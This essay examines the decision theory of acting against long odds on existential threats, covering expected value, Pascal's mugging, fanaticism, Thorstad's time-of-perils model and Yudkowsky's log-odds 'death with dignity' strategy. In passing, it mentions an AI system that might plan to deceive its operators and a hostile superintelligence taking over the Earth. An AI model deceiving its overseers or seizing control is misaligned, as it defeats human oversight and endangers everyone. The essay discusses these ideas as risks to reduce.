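# Acting against long odds in the face of existential threats

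## The question and the quantities it turns on

Acting against long odds means working for a goal that one will probably not reach. The problem is hardest where the goal is survival. A member of a resistance group may judge that the occupying army will win, and a scientist may judge that some war or technology will probably end human history. Both still care about the goal, and they have to choose whether to carry on as before, try other methods, take up a different goal, or stop. The subject draws on philosophy for rules about choosing under uncertainty and on history for cases.

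Long odds mean that the goal is unlikely to be reached, whatever any one person does. How much a given person's work would change those odds is a separate question, and much of the confusion over whether to go on comes from treating the two as the same.

### Threats to humanity and threats to a society

An existential threat to humanity is a threat to its survival or its long-term potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A danger is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples their prospects for good. Bostrom kept the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and terminal, which would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Concepts of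 existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why extinction alone makes a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually in any case, so only premature extinction counts as a catastrophe. Some outcomes with survivors also look about as bad, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny or a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns.

The other sense is smaller in scale. The Copenhagen School, scholars who study how leaders turn political issues into security emergencies, calls the thing under threat the "referent object". Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that this is often the state, including its government, society and territory. An existential threat to a society is a threat to its continued existence. The School's account also gives some reason to be wary of the label, since the people who declare such threats usually hold power already, and the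 declaration helps them justify emergency measures.

An event can be existential for a group without being existential for humanity. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable for humanity because humanity could eventually recover, but he noted that it could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. He gives genocide that annihilates a people as his example of a danger that is both local and terminal.

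A defeated society usually leaves survivors, who may go into exile, keep their language, or rebuild a generation later. Even a collapse (a large, rapid and lasting loss of political order, population or complexity) need not kill everyone. Extinction leaves nobody to try again. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes at length the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. He thought the difference between the last two was very much bigger, because killing everyone also removes all the history that might have followed.

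Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, points out that most people regard adding extra people to the world as ethically neutral. Anyone who holds that view and also thinks that the absence of future generations would be a terrible loss needs to explain how the two fit together.

The two kinds of threat also differ in how much people can learn from past failures. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can manage threats to humanity by trial and error, because there would be no chance to try again after a failure. Many societies have fallen and left records, but humanity has never gone extinct, so all the historical evidence about struggles for survival concerns threats to societies. Anyone who applies that evidence to threats to humanity is arguing by analogy.

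### Four quantities

Whether to go on or stop depends on the probability of success, how much difference one's effort makes, the value of what is at stake, and what one must give up to continue.

The probability of success has to be an estimate. Bostrom argued in 2002 that a decision must rest on the best current estimate, even if later knowledge overturns it. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could yet rule it out, so Bostrom counts it as a real risk given what they knew. Estimates can also be too pessimistic. Bostrom repeats a report that the mathematician John von Neumann, a key architect of early American nuclear strategy, called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Many people who worry about human survival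 do not think the odds are long. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had examined the issue. On those figures, humanity will probably avoid existential catastrophe this century, so the question of long odds arises only for people who are much more pessimistic.

The difference an effort makes is the change it causes in the probability of success. Estimating it means comparing that probability with and without the effort.

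The value at stake is how much better success would be than failure, not how good success would be on its own. If losing a war would leave most people alive under a bad government, less is at stake than if losing would kill everyone.

One quantity is what a person gives up by acting. It includes whatever they spend or risk, which for members of a resistance movement may be their lives. It also includes what the same effort could have done elsewhere, which is easy to forget. For example, someone who spends a year on a failing campaign could have spent that year working on a hospital.

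Put together, these give a simple rule: act when the difference made, multiplied by the value at stake, exceeds what the best alternative would achieve. (If the work carries dangers that the alternative does not, one subtracts them first.)

### Expected value

The rule applies expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella scores 4 whatever the weather, getting wet scores 2, and walking dry with free hands scores 8. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is higher than the 4 for carrying it. So the walker should leave it behind, although rain is more likely than not.

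The scores in that example measure "utility", which most decision theorists now understand as the strength of a person's preferences. Broome thinks one can work directly with how good the outcomes are. On either view, the most likely outcome need not determine the right choice. Broome gives the example of a fire extinguisher, which it may be right to buy even though the house will probably never catch fire.

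Suppose a cause with long odds has a chance p of success without the effort and p + d with it. Let S be the value of success and F the value of failure.

- Expected value with the effort: (p + d) × S + (1 − p − d) × F
- Expected value without it: p × S + (1 − p) × F
- The first minus the second: d × (S − F)

The starting probability p has dropped out. What remains is the difference made times the value at stake.

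### Why "we will probably lose" settles so little

A project that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% does twice as much good, on average, as one that raises it from 90% to 90.5%, if the two cost the same and their goals are equally valuable. Over a thousand repetitions, the first would turn ten failures into successes and the second would turn five. The people working on the first would still fail 980 times.

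If success is worth 1,000 units in either case, work on the long shot is worth 10 units and work on the safer cause is worth 5. If the same work elsewhere would reliably produce 8, the long shot is worth pursuing, but people working on the safer cause should switch, even though their side is very likely to win.

This depends on how many percentage points each effort adds to the chance of success, not on the long shot's chance having doubled. A project that raises a chance from 0.1% to 0.2% also doubles it, but adds only one success in a thousand, a fifth of what the safer cause gains.

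So "we will probably lose" does not entail "my effort is useless". The inference is still tempting, and people in climate politics dispute it. McKinnon (2014), in *Climate Change*, examined two forms of personal despair, one about the inefficacy of cutting one's own emissions and one about being unable to make a difference to climate change by doing so. She argued that the judgements behind both are unsound. Nguyen, in *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown*, replies that despair is a rationally apt response to the crisis. They may disagree partly about which quantity despair is supposed to track. A person can have good evidence for despairing of the outcome and still have work to do that passes the test.

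The reverse inference, from "we will probably win" to "my effort is useful", fails too. Elections are a good example because they are among the few cases where anyone has calculated the difference one person makes. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) multiplies the chance that a voter's state will be necessary for an electoral college victory by the chance that the state's vote will be tied if it is necessary. A week before the 2008 American presidential election, the result was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter. For the 2016 election, Gelman (2016) found practically no chance that one vote in Maryland, Vermont, Idaho, Wyoming or Oklahoma would affect the electoral college. A Democrat's vote does equally little in Maryland, where the party is nearly certain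 to win, and in Oklahoma, where it is nearly certain to lose.

In a single election, a supporter of the underdog has practically the same chance of deciding the result as a supporter of the favourite, because a tie is the same event for both camps. That chance need not be negligible. Toby Ord's proof, printed in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), shows that if the result is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The proof uses the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, and assumes only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak.

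Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, applied the whole rule to a vote of this kind. He was answering writers who thought that utilitarians should ignore very tiny chances, a view that would leave utilitarians no reason to vote or to support a revolutionary movement. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of electing the better candidate in a country of 200 million people. The number of people affected roughly offsets the tiny chance, so the expected benefit is twice the benefit to the average citizen. Voting is therefore worthwhile if that average benefit is more than half the burden of going to vote.

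Work for a cause that is nearly sure to succeed can pass the same test. Lewis (2023), in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", gives the example of airline pilots, who practise for engine failures that most of them will never face. He puts the risk of a fatal crash from engine failure at no more than one in a million flights. A pilot who skipped the training would very probably never crash as a result, but few people think the training is irrational, given how bad a crash would be.

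### Where the probability comes back in

There is a kind of work that does lose value as the odds worsen. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) divides the impact of an action into two parts, measured against a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. With P for the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, the impact of action x over baseline b is:

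(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The left-hand part is the gain from changing the chance of survival. The right-hand part is the gain from making the future better given survival, and it shrinks as the chance of survival falls. The same sum works for a single country. Suppose that exiles draft a better constitution for use after liberation, which would make victory 5% more valuable but no more likely. If victory is worth 1,000 units and failure nothing, the draft is worth 45 units when the chance of victory is 90%, and half a unit when the chance is 1%. People facing long odds thus have some reason to prefer work that raises the chance of victory over work that helps only after a victory.

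The probability of success can also be evidence of how much difference a project makes. In an election, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls as the result becomes more certain in either direction. If other contests work the same way, a project that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% may be much harder to find than one that raises it from 90% to 90.5%. The example above assumes that someone has found a project of the first kind.

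Nobody can measure a difference of one percentage point in the chance of winning a war, let alone in a species' chance of survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality. It lists imprecise probabilities as one of four major challenges to the theory, along with infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, and risk aversion. The rule of maximizing expected utility is still useful under those conditions, mostly as a guide to which question to ask. People naturally ask whether they will win, but what would change if they stopped is usually more relevant to the decision.

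### Four answers

People who have argued about this choice give four main answers. The first is to act because the stakes are so large that even a very small difference would matter a great deal. The second is to concentrate on improving the odds, however poor they are. Ladish takes this view about artificial intelligence in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure), and then looks for the frame of mind that would best serve that aim. The third answer is to act for reasons that do not depend on winning, including expressive reasons, which concern what the act stands for. The fourth is to stop, or to choose another goal, because the effort would do more good elsewhere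 or now demands too much sacrifice.

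## Acting because the stakes are large

If enough is at stake, a person can do more good by improving the odds very slightly than by spending the time on anything else. Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in 2013, applying it to the survival of humanity.

### The size of the future

Bostrom assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. He then estimates how many lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. His cautious figure is at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, which assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at any one time. If he allows for the settlement of space, his lower bound is 10³⁴ years of human life. If future minds run mainly on computers, the lower bound is 10⁵⁴ years, or 10⁵² ordinary lives.

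On the cautious figure, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million, is worth 100 million lives. For the computer scenario, Bostrom supposes that the estimate has only a 1% chance of being right and that someone lowers the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. He values that at a hundred billion times a billion lives. (His inputs actually give an answer ten billion times larger. The slip makes no difference to his conclusion, which gives some idea of how little the conclusion depends on the exact numbers.)

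Bostrom draws from this a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and grants that there are other moral ends. He contrasts it with "maximin", the rule of choosing the action whose worst case is best. Nobody can rule out extinction entirely, so maximin would require people to act as if it were coming, which Bostrom thinks would mean they should all start partying. Under maxipok, people who expect a catastrophe should still try to make it less likely.

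The starting odds don't affect the calculation, so a pessimist and an optimist who put the same value on survival will both arrive at the figure of 100 million lives. The numbers are much smaller for a single society. If defeat would kill all ten million people in a country, one chance in 100 million of saving them is worth a tenth of a life. A member of a resistance movement can still argue from the stakes, but needs to make a larger difference to the odds. One chance in 100,000 would be worth 100 lives.

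Applied to humanity, the argument leaves little room for other priorities. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a blog post, considers ten ways to escape it and finds a counter-argument to each. One is that aliens may already occupy most of the universe, so humanity has less to lose, but the expected future is still large enough to sustain the argument even for someone who is 99.999% confident of this. The post also points out that the argument could require acts most people find repugnant, such as torturing a huge number of kittens to reduce the risk by a tiny fraction of a percent. It is reasonable to ask whether something is wrong with multiplying the inputs if no realistic change to them can alter the conclusion.

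### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this worry as a short dialogue. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, had named the problem two years earlier.) A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers him 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the man has that much and so trusts the larger promise less.

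The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life instead. Pascal values every extra day as much as the last, without limit. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so his expected gain is 100 days minus the one he gives up. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

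Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, noticed that the mugger never objects to Pascal's earlier reasoning that a bigger promise is harder to believe. If the probability that the mugger will keep his promise falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, a bigger promise never makes the deal more attractive. But to rely on this, Pascal would have to be sure that his confidence keeps falling this fast as the reward grows, and the mugger can raise the reward just by talking.

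Baumann's point doesn't help much either when the size of the prize doesn't depend on a stranger's word. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants a pint, and his case rests on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that everyday actions will affect it. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives similarly rests on the claim that the Earth could stay habitable for a billion years, which is not suspicious in the way that a claim to magical powers is.

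### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Pascal looks foolish, and most philosophers take that as evidence against his reasoning. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* disagrees. In its main example, a donor has $2,000. One charity would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and so bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

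Fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, holds that for any modest good and any probability above zero, however small, there is a finite prize so large that having that chance of winning it is better than having the modest good for certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) includes a matching claim about disasters, that for every bad outcome, there is a tiny chance of an extreme disaster that is even worse.

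Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition, since the donor will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. He replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when it had a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, many respondents thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This evidence weakens the intuition against fanaticism, but it gives no positive reason to accept the view.

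His positive arguments rest on weaker premises than expected value theory. The first is about a chain of trades. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, describes a chain like this in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more happy year. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 99.9%. That looks like a good trade. Each later offer again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and it looks good for the same reason. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and will almost certainly die that night.

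There are only three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must take at least one of them:

- Accept every trade. They call such theories reckless, because they give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain.
- Refuse at some point. This is timid, because it means passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
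- Hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This denies transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements must end with something better than what it started from.

Most people who find Pascal foolish will choose to be timid, and Wilkinson's other arguments are about what timidity commits them to. If multiplying every prize by the same factor never changes which of two gambles is better, a person who rejects fanaticism must have a cut-off probability. Just above it, some finite prize makes the gamble better than a modest sure thing, and just below it no prize does, however large. Wilkinson finds it absurd that such a small change in probability should matter so much. The alternative is to let the scale of the prizes matter, which means ranking two pairs of gambles differently even though they differ only in scale.

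Another argument updates Parfit's objection about ancient Egypt. A common way to avoid fanaticism is to cap how much value can count, so that each extra good life adds less when the world already contains many. Whether to save one life or gamble on a huge number may then depend on how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt, though neither option affects anyone who lived there. Wilkinson's "Indology Objection" adds that people who reject fanaticism will often not rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more about such remote events.

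These arguments make timid theories look strange, but Wilkinson's case is comparative, and a reader who finds fanaticism even stranger can accept the strangeness of timidity. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post inspired by Beckstead and Thomas's paper, takes a more relaxed view. It treats decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge, and says people can then do without it, as they have for most of history. This seems reasonable for Pascal's mugging. It also implies that Bostrom's multiplication can't settle much, since the values he multiplies are about as large as values get. Decision theory still works for resistance movements and threatened states, where millions of lives are at stake.

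### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to resist the mugger is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Wilkinson names Bradley Monton among the philosophers who propose this. If the threshold is 1 in a quadrillion, Pascal can treat the mugger's promise as worthless and keep his wallet. This is simple and probably describes what most people do. It is also a timid view, so it has the problems described above.

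A more practical objection, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen has pressed, is that many ignored contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, and 100,000 people could each raise the chance of humanity's survival by 1 in 10 million. If each of them rounds this down to zero and does nothing, together they forgo a one-percentage-point increase in that chance. Voters applying the same threshold would all have stayed at home in the 2008 American presidential election, when even the most influential votes had only about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result.

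Someone who wants to keep the threshold could apply it to what the whole group can achieve. But then they have to say which group counts, and one person usually decides only whether to join, not whether the other 99,999 will. Repeated risks raise a similar problem. A pilot who ignores the one-in-a-million risk on each flight will never practise for engine failure, although the risk over a whole career is much larger.

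The effect of discounting also depends on which probability has to pass the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends a version of discounting, applies the threshold to the change in probability that a trade offers. By that test, a person's work against a very likely catastrophe could count for nothing if it barely changes the catastrophe's probability.

### A large risk and a small difference

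Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think all this does not address their position. They believe artificial intelligence will probably destroy humanity unless people prevent it, so they see no need to appeal to tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky explicitly disavows multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts when choosing between causes. He thinks that if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a better chance.

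He accepts that an extra dollar raises the probability of success only very slightly, but points out that this is true of any large effort that either succeeds or fails. He thinks the reasoning becomes Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability. Bensinger similarly argues that a 1 in 100 chance of survival (a number he made up for the example) would be much too high for humanity to give up. But he thinks hard work would obviously not be worth doing if it could only raise the odds from one in a number with 10¹⁰⁰ zeros to five times that.

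This is a good answer to the charge that their whole cause is a mugging. It doesn't show that any particular person should join, because one person's work may barely reduce even a large risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50%, and the work of 100,000 people lowers it to 49%. Each person lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million on average, the same as if they had together lowered it from 2% to 1%. If astronomers discovered a huge asteroid heading for Earth that nobody could deflect, the risk would be close to 100%, but work on deflecting it would be worth nothing.

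So an individual still has to act on a small probability. Yudkowsky's point about slices gives a decent reason to do so, and the same reasoning supports voting. But the reasoning depends on the whole effort having a respectable chance of success, which people who think the odds are very long may not believe. If humanity has one chance in a billion even with everybody's help, then everybody's help adds at most that much.

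### How much future survival would bring

The argument so far has treated the value of survival as fixed, whatever the risk. Thorstad (2022) drops this assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, every century that humanity survives is worth v. Every century carries the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, but can't change the risk in later centuries.

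- If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v/r.
- The action raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
- The action is therefore worth (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means more risk to remove but also a shorter expected future for those who survive this century. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Even removing it entirely is worth only v, the value of one century.

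Pessimism lowers the value of each percentage point of risk reduction. Taking one point off a risk of 20% is worth 0.05v, while taking one point off a risk of 2% is worth 0.5v. The value at stake is v/r, so a person who expects high risk in every century has less to protect in this one.

Bostrom's cautious figure is much lower in this model. His 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last ten million centuries, but if the risk is 20% per century, the chance of lasting even 50 centuries is about 1 in 70,000. With a billion lives per century, the value at stake is five billion lives, and reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth 50 lives instead of 100 million. Fifty lives is still a lot for one person to save, but it can be compared with the good done by a hospital or a malaria charity, and the comparison could go either way. Thorstad himself allows that some work on existential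 risk may be cost-effective enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive today. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common mistakes makes the value of reducing these risks substantially lower than leading estimates.

The model is crude, and Thorstad tries several more generous versions. If the value of each century grows linearly, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 20% and 50v when r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth therefore raises the value of cutting risk far more for optimists than for pessimists, because optimists expect humanity to survive long enough to enjoy it. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which nobody knows how to do, is worth only five-ninths of v when r is 20%.

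### The time of perils

A better reply for pessimists is that the risk may not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" once they have technologies that can destroy them. Some perish, while others place limits on what people may do and come through safely. If humanity is in such a period, surviving it could lead to a very long future.

Thorstad adds this to the model by supposing the risk is 20% per century for some number of centuries and then drops permanently. The table shows the value, in multiples of v, of cutting this century's risk by 10%.

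| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Values are large only when the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward*, his later paper on the same model, illustrates this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but who will probably live a long and happy life if they survive. That person should put a lot of effort into surviving. If the same daily risk lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make their remaining time as happy as possible.

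Thorstad doubts that the perilous period will be short. Pessimists think risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and future technologies will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. One virtue Ord hopes humanity will acquire is unity. Several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people such a nation has to care about by at most twenty. Pessimists need a much larger change than that.

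Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise economic argument. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he has two main doubts. First, the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Second, the result assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country has a reason to leave that spending to others.

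Settling other planets would protect humanity mainly against natural disasters. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, but the total risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth.

These objections show that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support, but it could still be true. Thorstad also sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. People who think that artificial intelligence is the main threat may well expect something like this, with one great danger soon and safety afterwards. If this is the only perilous century, Thorstad's formula reduces to the difference made (f × r) times v, divided by the later risk. The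 present risk then no longer lowers the value of survival, and the stakes can be enormous however poor the odds are now.

A small country has much more to gain from surviving a war if it expects lasting peace afterward than if it expects another invasion every generation. People who expect repeated dangers can still have good reason to fight the present one, but mostly for the sake of those who would live in the years before the next.

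## Trying to improve very poor odds

Someone who decides that the stakes justify acting still has to choose what to do, and very poor odds make it hard to tell which work is useful. If the chance of success rounds to zero both before and after a project, most people will conclude that the project achieved nothing. Yudkowsky proposed a way around this problem in an April 2022 blog post about artificial intelligence (AI), under the slogan "death with dignity".

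### Death with dignity

Yudkowsky had spent about two decades on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. By 2022 he thought that nobody would solve it before some company built a system able to kill everyone. As an example, he cited Chris Olah's research into what happens inside neural networks. He thought this work would, at best, let someone at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give a speculative warning that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He expected the managers to carry on anyway, because the warning was uncertain and competitors were close behind.

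He advised people to stop setting their hearts on survival, which he did not expect, and to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. This sounds like resignation, but he gave dignity a technical meaning. He measured it by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are:

L = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Each extra unit of L, called a bit, doubles the odds. At a 50% chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 1 and L is 0. At 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999 and L is about −10. Adding one bit raises a 0.1% chance to about 0.2% and a 50% chance to about 67%. These gains are equal in bits, but rounded to the nearest percentage point, the first chance goes from 0% to 0%, which is how Yudkowsky described the problem.

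This makes it possible to compare projects when survival looks hopeless with any of them. A researcher can prefer a project worth four bits to one worth three. Bits also add up neatly, since two projects that each double the odds are worth two bits together, whatever the starting point. (A chance of exactly zero has no log odds, and no project could double it. Yudkowsky's zeros are very small numbers that he rounded down.)

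He also recommended this work because, if his view of the problem turned out to be wrong in some helpful way, people who had made a serious effort would be better placed to use the opportunity. He warned them not to count on such a helpful error. When engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner than they expected and rarely flies better.

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, and some readers wondered whether he meant it. According to a clarification he endorsed, only the title and the final answer, which played with the idea that the whole post was a joke, were not serious.

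### What one bit is worth

The logistic success curve turns log odds into probability. It is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so one more bit of log odds raises the probability much more when the odds are about even than when they are very poor or very good.

| Chance before | Chance after one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
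| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Expected value depends on the last column. If the same thing is at stake, a bit gained at 50% does about 167 times as much good as a bit gained at 0.1%. Counting bits hides this difference and distorts comparisons between long shots and causes that are already likely to succeed. Raising a chance from 1% to 2% adds about twelve times as many bits as raising one from 90% to 90.5%, but does only twice as much good.

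Log odds are a reasonable way to compare projects within one cause, but a bad way to choose between causes or decide how hard to work. Yudkowsky seems to accept this. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. He also thought that times when the curve is steeper matter more.

Even close colleagues disagree about where people are on the curve. In a survey about a year earlier, five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. One more bit would add about 17 percentage points to the chance of survival under the most optimistic of these estimates, and about two under the most pessimistic.

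When survival is very unlikely, gaining one bit (doubling the odds) is worth more if other people will add more bits. Starting from 0.1%, five bits raise the chance of survival to only 3%, but another five raise it to 51%. The early contributors deserve some credit for the later gains, because later contributors would have achieved much less without them. Yudkowsky advised against relying on such later gains. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each while other developments made the situation worse.

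Maximising average log odds can also lead to strange choices when the odds are uncertain. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But the average of the two log odds corresponds to a chance of only 0.32%, so a person maximising average log odds would choose the flat 0.5% and make humanity slightly more likely to die out. They might also refuse to find out how bad the situation was, since learning the answer would lower their average log odds.

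When a reader raised this problem, Yudkowsky compared his advice to a careful gambler's practice of staking only part of their money at a time. Betting everything on a 51% chance of doubling it is profitable on average, but a gambler who does this ten times in a row has only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. People who expect many more chances to make small improvements should similarly collect bits and protect what they have. He agreed that the long-term goal is the probability itself. This makes log odds a rule of thumb for people near the bottom of the curve. That claim is narrower than the one the post seems to make, but easier to defend.

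### Convenient assumptions

People facing poor odds often reason that if some unwelcome fact is true, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is false and plan on that basis. The expected value argument for this is that a plan only needs to work in worlds where something can work.

Yudkowsky thinks people should never do this. His practical objection is that nobody stops at one assumption. People are tempted to make another with each new piece of bad news, and they rarely keep count. Five independent assumptions with a 20% chance each are all true only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). A plan that would work nine times out of ten if all five were true adds at most 0.03 percentage points to the chance of survival. A dull project that adds 0.1 points without any of the assumptions does three times as much good, although it looks much less impressive to someone who has forgotten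 them.

He also thinks that people overrate plans in unfamiliar fields. If a plan to control AI seems certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance, and he dismisses one that seems 40% likely to work. These numbers are only his judgement, and applied strictly they would rule out most first attempts at anything. But he is right that a plan that depends on several unlikely things leaves no room for ordinary mistakes, and that it takes money and people away from work that would be useful in more of the situations that might arise.

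Yudkowsky applies the same rule to honesty. He argues against telling supporters that the odds are better than they are, even to keep them calm and raise money. If an opportunity did appear, he says, people would have to coordinate quickly, and nobody would believe those who had been lying to them.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts nearly all of this strategy but dislikes the name, because the thought of dying well drains his motivation. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, where an out is a possible development that would still let a losing player win. In Texas hold 'em poker, a player with four hearts and one card to come may be losing to a pair, but nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so the player has nine outs and about a 20% chance of winning. Similarly, a Magic: The Gathering player who is far behind thinks about which draws could still win and plays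 as if one of them were coming, because playing to limit the damage would almost always just delay the loss.

Ladish thinks it is legitimate to pick one step necessary for survival and work on it, even when the other steps will probably fail. This looks very much like assuming something convenient, but he separates assumptions that merely make people comfortable from things that must go right for anyone to survive. If survival requires five independent steps that each have a 20% chance, the total chance is 0.03%. Raising one step from 20% to 40% doubles that total, a gain of about one bit, while just assuming that the step will succeed leaves it unchanged.

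Readers objected that a card player knows the deck and can count the outs, while nobody knows all the outs in life. A plan that seems to be the only hope may ruin other outs that the planner never thought of. One possible out is that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case almost any desperate plan does worse than ordinary sensible work. Another reader worried that a hundred people each playing to their own outs, without shared leadership, will get in each other's way.

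Ladish replies that no one will find outs unless someone looks for them, and that constant criticism had discouraged people from proposing plans. He admits he knows of no outs himself, but he works on things an out would probably require, such as recruiting talented people or buying time. This answers the objection fairly well, but it also gives up most of what the card game analogy offered, since he is no longer pursuing a particular out.

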